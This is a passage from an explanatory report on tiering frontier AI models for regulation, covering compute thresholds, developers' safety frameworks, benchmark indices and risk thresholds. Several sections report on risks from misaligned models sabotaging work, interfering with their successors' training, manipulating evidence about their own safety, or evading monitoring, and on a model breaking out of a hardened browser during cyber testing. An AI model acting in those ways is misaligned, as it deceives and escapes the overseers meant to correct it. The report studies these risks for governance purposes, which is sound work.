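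The two methods use different information, so a regulator can use one to check the other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes this as a way to verify what developers declare. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many it supplied and for how long, even if it never sees the model. To find undeclared training runs, the study considers protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

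For mixture-of-experts models, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. Suppose a model has the same 4×10^11 parameters as the example model but uses only a tenth of them for each token. Training it on the same data takes 3.6×10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. The formula also doesn't account for numerical precision. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, although many chips can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second.

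### What belongs in the total

These methods work well for pre-training. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts pre-training at 90% to 99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its law. Epoch AI points out that developers now rely heavily on methods other than pre-training that can use a lot of compute and often go uncounted.

Reinforcement learning is one of them. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader (often another model) scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results. If the example model writes 5×10^12 tokens of attempts and trains on all of them, each token takes two operations per parameter to write and six to learn from:

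8 × 4×10^11 × 5×10^12 = 1.6×10^25 FLOP.

That adds 44% to the pre-training total, and it leaves out the grader.

Synthetic data, meaning training data that another model has written, can change the tier. Suppose the developer wants a cheaper model with 5×10^10 parameters and trains it on 2×10^13 tokens, half of which the example model has written. This is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The total depends on how far back the developer counts:

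| What the developer counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 6×10^24 |
| The above, plus writing the synthetic data | 1.4×10^25 |
| The above, plus training the model that wrote the data | 5×10^25 |

Only the narrowest count is below the EU threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as part of training compute, which suggests a total of 1.4×10^25 FLOP. But if the developer had bought the synthetic data or found it online, it might not know how much compute was used to generate it.

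Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that downstream companies fine-tune models too often for anyone to keep measuring it. This position was reasonable in 2024, but they also report that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A count that leaves out those improvements may therefore miss much of a model's ability even if it includes most of the compute.

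Erben and colleagues would instead include, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, and allow exclusions only under clear criteria. They acknowledge that such advice dates quickly, and say their recommendations would probably have been different had they written a year earlier.

### The thresholds in law and in proposals

| Law or proposal | Threshold | What takes on the duties | Status in December 2026 |
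|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The model | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | The model | Revoked in 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Mainly the developer | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Mainly the developer | Enacted |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25 | Models classed as frontier | Proposal |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first of these thresholds. A company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, describe how it protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The order also set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

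California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) keeps the 10^26 threshold but uses it mainly to identify companies. According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates, have the most demanding duties. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, only these large developers need a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how a company handles catastrophic risks.

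New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach, with the same 10^26 threshold and revenue test for large developers. Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The difference between grading a model and grading a developer matters for the example model. In the EU, its 3.6×10^25 FLOP put it in the upper tier regardless of what else its developer does. In California, it is not a frontier model, and if the developer has never started a larger training run, SB 53 doesn't apply to the company. If the developer then begins training a model with 2×10^26 FLOP, the company becomes a frontier developer and must publish a framework if its revenue is high enough. The example model still needs no transparency report.

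Anthropic's draft bill, which the company circulated in the US Congress in October 2026, sets its compute threshold at a tenth of the states'. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill classes models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems.

Changing the compute threshold in California's SB 53 would take another vote of the legislature. An earlier version of the bill let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers it covers, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by 1 January 2027. The European Commission can itself change the EU threshold, but has left it at 10^25 FLOP.

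### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for danger and want regulators to use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. When a model crosses the threshold, the regulator should learn that it exists, and the developer should have to spend money on understanding its risks. The results of that work, such as tests of dangerous abilities, should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would let a regulator require some precautions based on compute alone, provided that it could lift them if they turned out to be unnecessary.

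A filter has to work early, which gives compute an advantage. The developer of the example model has to choose the number of parameters and tokens before it books the chips, so it knows the rough total months in advance. It can't yet know the model's scores on hacking tests, let alone how many hospitals will use it. Erben and colleagues therefore propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training.

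Training cost also rises with compute, so a threshold mostly exempts developers who could not afford to comply, such as students. The example model's training run takes about 27 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the full run would cost about $54 million, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million.

The developer also has trouble lowering its compute without making the model worse. Heim and Koessler argue that, for a given architecture and training method, less compute generally makes a model less capable and therefore less risky. A developer that trained the example model on a quarter of the data would get below 10^25 but have a weaker product to sell. The argument applies only if the architecture and training method stay the same. A developer with a better method can cut compute without losing capability, and might do so to save money or to stay below the threshold.

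California law uses much the same reasoning. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Training compute does well on all three criteria, unlike an estimate of possible deaths.

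### Frontier models below the threshold

The strongest evidence against a fixed threshold came from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more ability from the same compute. The figure includes post-training, such as reinforcement learning, according to a Twitter clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

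Most of the Claude models of 2026 are therefore not frontier models under SB 53. The law still covers Anthropic if at least one of its models has crossed 10^26, and Kaplan's "most" suggests that some have. This is a good argument for attaching duties to developers. The EU threshold is ten times lower, so it probably covers more of these models, but Kaplan also wrote that many of them used considerably less than 10^26, so some could be fairly close to the EU threshold.

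Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders can verify a developer's compute if they have its records or cloud bills, but without these they have evidently been guessing.

Better methods have been spreading through the whole industry. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many different tests on a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, the time needed for a tenfold saving is

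log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years,

or about 15 months. A developer could thus match a 10^26 model with 10^25 FLOP little more than a year later. After two years the saving would be 36-fold, and the ability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take 2.8×10^23. That is not far above the 10^23 at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

The rate is uncertain. Another LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a figure ten times higher, which would shorten the time for a tenfold saving to less than seven months. A critic replied that this result comes largely from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026) explains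 in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In that case, the savings at 10^23 FLOP would be smaller than the sixfold estimate implies. Even at threefold a year, a tenfold saving would take 25 months, about as long as the EU took between publishing its law and enforcing the duties for models.

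### Compute, loss and ability

The case for compute thresholds depends on two relationships. Researchers found that more pre-training compute reliably lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Lower loss tends to come with greater ability. Recent data have weakened the case for the second relationship, suggesting that a model can have lower loss without greater ability, or greater ability without lower loss.

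OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, measures of the models' abilities did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree on why.

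Radar Digital reports that, in Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but rising scores on the company's index of abilities (130, 133 and 140). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length, yet it scored 137 against o3's 149. The two companies measure loss on different data, and Anthropic's evaluations used different settings for different models, so small gaps mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to dismiss.

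Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies use loss to set shared limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan replied that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all, and worried that limiting it would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks. A threshold that counted only pre-training compute would create the same incentive. One that counts all training compute avoids this problem, but it gives an operation spent predicting web pages the same weight as one spent learning to hack, even though the second may add far more to a dangerous ability.

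### Should the threshold go up or down?

Erben and colleagues accept that the link between compute and ability has weakened. They still consider compute the best proxy available before deployment, but only for identifying frontier models. They recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing the threshold regularly, but they don't settle on a new figure. The main appeal of a short list is that an office with a few dozen technical staff can examine 15 models closely, whereas if the list grows to 200, most of the reports may go unread.

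A threshold that follows the frontier has to rise as the largest training runs grow. A threshold that marks a fixed level of danger has to fall as methods improve, because a model that can help somebody build a weapon doesn't become safer when it gets cheaper to train. With the two growth rates already mentioned, fourfold a year for the largest runs and sixfold for efficiency, a threshold of 10^25 would move after two years to

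- 10^25 × 4^2 = 1.6×10^26 FLOP to follow the frontier, or
- 10^25 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8×10^23 FLOP to follow a fixed ability.

The two results differ by a factor of almost 600, so no compromise figure can serve both purposes. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which favours raising its threshold. But the upper tier exists because of the harm a model could do, which favours lowering it. The Commission hasn't said publicly which purpose the threshold serves, and leaving it at 10^25 postpones the choice.

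Heim and Koessler list further reasons to raise or lower the threshold. Regulators should raise it if they learn that models just above it pose little risk. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, small companies will also start to cross a fixed threshold, and supervising them will cost everyone more. But regulators may need to lower it if more people want to misuse AI or society becomes less able to cope with an attack.

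David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes Anthropic's bill because of its effect on small companies. In October 2026 he wrote that its threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, and he repeated the objection on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he considers 10^25 FLOPs far too low because leading models use about 10^27, and he thinks compliance costs would help rich laboratories against smaller rivals.

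Kaplan's disclosure came four days later and undermines the comparison with 10^27. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models exceeded the proposed threshold by a factor of less than ten, not a hundred. A threshold of 10^26 would not have covered them, which may be one reason Anthropic proposed a lower figure. Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. At $2 per chip-hour, a start-up can cross 10^25 by spending $14 million on chips, which is not an unusual budget for an AI company. The burden on the start-up depends on what the law then requires. Filling in a notification form would cost almost nothing, but months of adversarial testing could cost as much as the training.

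### What compute leaves out

An engineer who derives an integrity level asks what could happen if a function fails, how bad it would be and what else could prevent it. Training compute doesn't measure any of these. The travel assistant, the hospital assistant and the plant agent all use a model trained with 3.6×10^25 FLOP, but hazard analysis gave them levels from none to SIL 4. Sorting models by compute is a little like setting the development assurance level of aircraft software by the size of the program. Larger programs probably do contain more critical functions on average, but aircraft certification bases the level on the effects of a failure.

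Even for misuse, where the use is unknown and ability matters most, training compute doesn't show what kind of ability a model has. Two developers could each spend 2×10^25 FLOP, one on a model that translates novels and the other on a model that finds flaws in software, and both models would exceed the EU threshold by the same amount. Biden's order handled this better by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences. This used the type of training data to identify one kind of hazard, and it allowed for the possibility that a small model could be dangerous within a narrow field.

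SB 53 does define severity. The bill-tracking site PolicyRisk summarises the law's "catastrophic risk" as a single incident likely to kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which is close to the top category in a conventional hazard analysis. But the definition affects only what a developer's framework has to cover. A company whose model could plausibly cause such an incident has no duties under the law if it trained the model with 9×10^25 operations and has never used more to train any other.

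Heim and Koessler would accept most of this, since they never wanted compute to replace risk assessment. They propose it as an initial filter, which works as long as the threshold covers nearly every model that a fuller assessment would find dangerous. If it also covers a harmless model, the developer wastes some money on tests and the regulator can then release the model from further duties. But later stages examine only models above the threshold, so they can't correct the omission of a dangerous one. This is a reason to set the threshold low and attach only light duties to it. The EU's threshold is low, but crossing it triggers all the extra duties of the EU's upper tier.

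## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Two models trained with the same compute can have very different abilities, so the leading AI companies also test for particular dangerous ones. Each company has a frontier safety framework, which lists the abilities it worries about and what it will do when a model has them. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

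Suppose the developer of the example model fears it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer first sets a capability threshold, which is a description of the ability, such as "significantly helps someone with a science degree to make and release a pathogen". The developer then tests the model, perhaps with exam questions on virology, or with a trial in which volunteers plan an attack on paper with and without the model's help. No test measures the ability itself, so experts must judge whether the results mean the model has reached the threshold. If it has, or if they can't tell, the developer applies the safeguards attached to that threshold, such as a filter on biological questions or tighter security around the weights.

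### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic adopted its framework in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep or improve the protections it calls ASL-3 |
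| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the scarce, world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them |
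| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | Seek much stronger security, log all critical development work, assess alignment, attack its own safeguards and publish externally reviewed reports |

The threshold for misaligned AI depends on use as well as ability. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where models could interfere with the training and testing of their successors. Anthropic can assess use in that setting because it is both developer and user, so it knows the operational context. A developer doesn't have that knowledge for the hospital assistant.

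ASL stands for AI Safety Level. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* matched each level of capability with a list of safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The 2025 version still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on with weak protections. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

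Anthropic has also stopped specifying tests in advance. The first version of its policy named particular evaluations and required a margin between a model's results and the next threshold. Since October 2024, the policy has instead required Anthropic to argue from all the available evidence, partly because fixed tests can miss new dangers and quickly go out of date. The change is sensible, but it makes the result harder for outsiders to predict or check.

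Anthropic's own experts write a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway.

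### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of ability, each with two levels:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the laboratory work without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
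| AI self-improvement | Gives every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, because a model that can break into well-protected systems could do so before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

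OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal compliance. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment.

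Astra was the first model to reach Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, disclosed that OpenAI could no longer rule out that level, and *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed it on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account.

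These results are impressive, but they aren't enough to determine the grade. A Critical rating requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and the expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge that success there would carry over to other systems. That inference seems reasonable, and it would have been strange to treat the model as less capable given the evidence.

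OpenAI then applied safeguards graded by capability. It required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, were trained or tested with tools. For Astra, it extended monitoring to all use with tools inside the company. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. The company also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers and trained the model to refuse more attacks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra went on general release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Reaching the top level therefore delayed Astra's release but didn't prevent it.

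### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has also revised its framework several times. The thresholds in the September 2025 version, called critical capability levels, cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and accelerating or automating AI research. A more exploratory section covers models that might use their reasoning to evade human control.

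The company also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, so that tests should give warning before a model becomes dangerous. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, but Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the critical level. After an alert, the company prepares a response plan, which its internal governance bodies review. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, the company has to make a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For the critical levels on AI research, it also has to make a safety case before large-scale internal use. Each critical level has a recommended degree of security for the model's weights.

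The three companies set thresholds for most of the same domains, but at different levels. For example, Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires progress to become twice as fast, while OpenAI's Critical level requires it to become five times as fast. A model that triggers one company's strongest safeguards could therefore be well below another's highest level.

### May 2025: a threshold Anthropic could not rule out

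Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Unlike with earlier models, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic training make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so.

The system card for Claude Opus 4, the document in which the company describes its tests of the model, reports a trial in which volunteers spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use the model averaged 63%. The trial showed that the model helped considerably with a written plan, but not how many of the volunteers could have carried out their plans in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty lies.

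The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen requests and answers for help with such weapons. Anthropic could exempt trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. It also paid outsiders to find ways past the classifiers and tightened security to make the weights harder to steal.

The decision to move Claude Opus 4 to a higher level of protection resembles the rule in IEC 62304 that medical software belongs in class C until the manufacturer justifies a lower class. In both cases, uncertainty leads to more protection, so a company doesn't benefit from inconclusive evidence. However, medical software starts in the highest class before anyone has examined it, while Claude Opus 4 moved up only because the tests for this danger were no longer reassuring.

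Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before applying it. The security requirements had already excluded threats from the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and the change excluded threats from all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that attackers were more likely to get help with weapons by finding a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than by stealing the model. The argument is plausible and Anthropic published it, but an aircraft manufacturer can't remove an objective from DO-178C the week before certification.

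### November 2026: a threshold met by expectation

The decision on automated research was harder because Anthropic had to measure its own progress. In February 2026, the company acknowledged that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its earlier threshold for AI research, and that the necessary judgements were "more subjective than we would like".

The current policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as two years of normal progress in one. In its example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in methods, which together are worth

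3 × 3 = 9 times as much compute.

Two years of ninefold gains multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so the pace of progress has doubled if a single year brings an 81-fold gain. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

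Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the threshold had not been met. METR, which had access to an unredacted version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures. In Anthropic's example, that would make a year's progress worth about 76 times as much compute instead of 81, a difference far too small to measure reliably. Most of the researchers working on the question at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

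AP (2026) summarised METR's wider assessment as showing that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't establish that AI caused the speedup, because a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips.

In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this determination on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

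The two statements are compatible. The system card was about one model, while the prospectus was about the company's progress, and the policy applies should Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling. Allowing expectations makes sense because faster progress shows up in benchmarks only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waited for proof might apply the safeguards too late. Anthropic had admitted in a previous version of the prospectus that it had once noticed an acceleration only afterwards.

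But a forecast is harder to check than a test. Anthropic didn't name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them or give a date. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models, and found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

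Meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to pursue the measures in the last row of its table, but not to stop. It had already started on some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October it had built an automated system to find jailbreaks, and had compared it with outsiders' attacks on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. It considers that goal complete. Anthropic has a firmer duty to delay only in certain circumstances. One is that it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses this threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Another is that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic can't match their protections. With several companies close to the frontier, the first situation may never arise.

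### How these thresholds differ from integrity levels

An engineer grading a reactor trip traces how a rise in pressure could lead to an explosion and what else might prevent it. A capability threshold specifies only what a model can do, and usually rests on assumptions about most of the pathway from that ability to harm. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, for example, assumes that scarce human expertise is the main barrier to making them. If the main barrier is actually specialised equipment, a model that replaces the experts is less dangerous than the threshold implies. If terrorists could do as much damage with a cruder weapon, the danger begins before a model reaches the threshold. Developers do study these pathways when they choose thresholds, and some estimate the harm directly.

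The pathways in the three frameworks also cover only a few kinds of harm. For example, none of the frameworks raises a model's grade because 20 hospitals rely on it for triage, and neither do the EU's tiers for models.

Crossing a capability threshold also changes the product more than it changes the standard of proof. The developer mostly adds filters, monitoring and security, and the frameworks rarely set a maximum failure rate for these safeguards. Anthropic's policy, for instance, sets a relative standard by requiring classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. In contrast, moving aircraft software from level C to level A leaves its function unchanged but requires more thorough tests and more independent checks.

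OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of attempts to get prohibited help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusal is treated as a safety function that operates on demand, the 8.5% failure rate would put it in SIL 1, the weakest of the four bands. This comparison is unfair to OpenAI because the tests consist of deliberate attacks and further classifiers back up the model, but it is also generous because real attackers can keep trying.

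Some higher levels require better evidence. Anthropic requires at least one outside expert to review the risk reports at its automated-research threshold. It also recommends that developers at that stage allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. As a distant aim, OpenAI wants this documentation to become as rigorous as a safety case in aviation or nuclear power.

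The largest difference is probably who controls the grade. An aircraft manufacturer does its own hazard analysis, but the FAA has to accept it, and the manufacturer doesn't write the standard. An AI company writes the threshold, runs the tests, interprets them and chooses the safeguards, and it can also change the threshold. On 8 July 2026, a week before the date covered by its August report, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated research would not be met if AI merely offset a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its normal pace without AI, and AI brought it back to normal, the threshold would not be met, even though AI had doubled the pace. Anthropic's reason was that it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, which a steady pace doesn't show. The change may well have improved the definition, but no outside body had to approve it.

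### METR's review of the argument about misalignment

Outside reviewers can partly make up for this. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's 186-page August report, identifies three sources of catastrophic risk in the report: misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In October 2026, METR reviewed the section on misaligned models, separately from its work on automated research.

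Anthropic built that section around eight claims. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed. It considered it very unlikely that a model had severe, undiscovered misalignment affecting its behaviour everywhere. It also argued that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent narrower problems from causing a catastrophe. Each claim had its own supporting evidence, which made the argument much closer to an engineering safety case than a list of test scores would have been.

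METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. It based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. It thought the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples withheld from the public version also led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

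This matters for grading because a model's limited ability is only a temporary reason for confidence in its safety. Anthropic's policy accounts for this. It allows a simple argument based on what models can't do while the risk is merely plausible, and calls for more evidence about their behaviour and monitoring later. If the company is also right that the pace of progress is about to double, it has less time to strengthen the rest of the argument.

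### Identifying high-impact models from benchmarks

Regulators could avoid some of the problems of developers grading their own models by ranking models on public tests. The EU AI Act needs a method like this because its upper tier is for models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and training compute is only a proxy for capability. A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined how to identify high-impact capabilities from benchmarks.

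One way to do this would be to combine many benchmarks into a single index and put every model within a fixed distance of the leader in the upper tier. On the combined index mentioned earlier, OpenAI's o3 scored 149, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140 and GPT-4.5 137. If these were the leading models and the permitted distance were 10 points, the cut-off would be 139. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be in the upper tier and GPT-4.5 would not, even though the three-point gap between them could come from different test settings. If a new model then scored 155, the cut-off would rise to 145 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would leave the tier without having changed.

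A fixed cut-off would avoid that last problem, but the regulator would have to decide which score is dangerous, and a general index doesn't show this. A model can score well overall because it is strong in translation and mathematics, even if it is weak at hacking, and a strong hacking result can be hidden by weak results elsewhere. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models that reach the maximum score. Once Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test could no longer separate it from a better hacker, and OpenAI had to write a new one. An index, like a compute threshold, is therefore better suited to finding the models that deserve a closer look than to deciding which safeguards they need. Unlike a compute threshold, it would catch a capable model trained with little compute, but nobody can calculate the score until the model exists.

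## Deriving model tiers from estimated harm

The owner of a chemical reactor can derive a safety integrity level (SIL) because they have decided how many bursts a year are tolerable. Compute and capability thresholds contain no such figure. The closest counterpart for AI models is a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of the harm a model may cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A tier could then be a band of estimated harm, much as a SIL is a band of failure rates.

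### From tolerable harm to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues want developers to choose a risk threshold first, then model how an AI's capabilities could lead to harm. This should show which capabilities would push the risk above that threshold without added safeguards, and those become the capability thresholds.

Suppose that five groups a year attempt a biological attack, that a successful attack kills 10,000 people, and that a regulator will accept one extra expected death a year from the example model. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most

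1 ÷ (5 × 10,000) = 0.00002, or 0.002 percentage points.

The reactor trip's safety integrity level (SIL) came from the same kind of calculation. But no trial with volunteers could detect a change of 0.002 percentage points, so experts would have to judge which score on a virology test corresponds to a change that small.

Even a rough limit would make capability thresholds less arbitrary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework for setting a threshold at "material uplift" in making weapons without defining how much uplift is material. Koessler and colleagues add that a common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a company compare dangers. Without a common unit, a company may unknowingly tolerate far more risk from hacking than from weapons. Choosing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to rationalise accepting a model's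 risk once the model is ready for sale.

They nevertheless advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and to let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them. Their main reason is that the estimates are unreliable, because there have been few incidents to learn from and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The knowledge needed to make the estimates is also divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about terrorists and hackers.

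A company can also exploit the uncertainty by choosing optimistic inputs. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no single assessor can easily sway the overall estimate. This would help against deliberate bias, but not against mistaken assumptions that all the assessors share.

The baseline for measuring added risk also needs a rule. If each company measures only the risk its model adds to a world that already contains its competitors' models, every company can call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing.

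### The Oxford and Berkeley proposals

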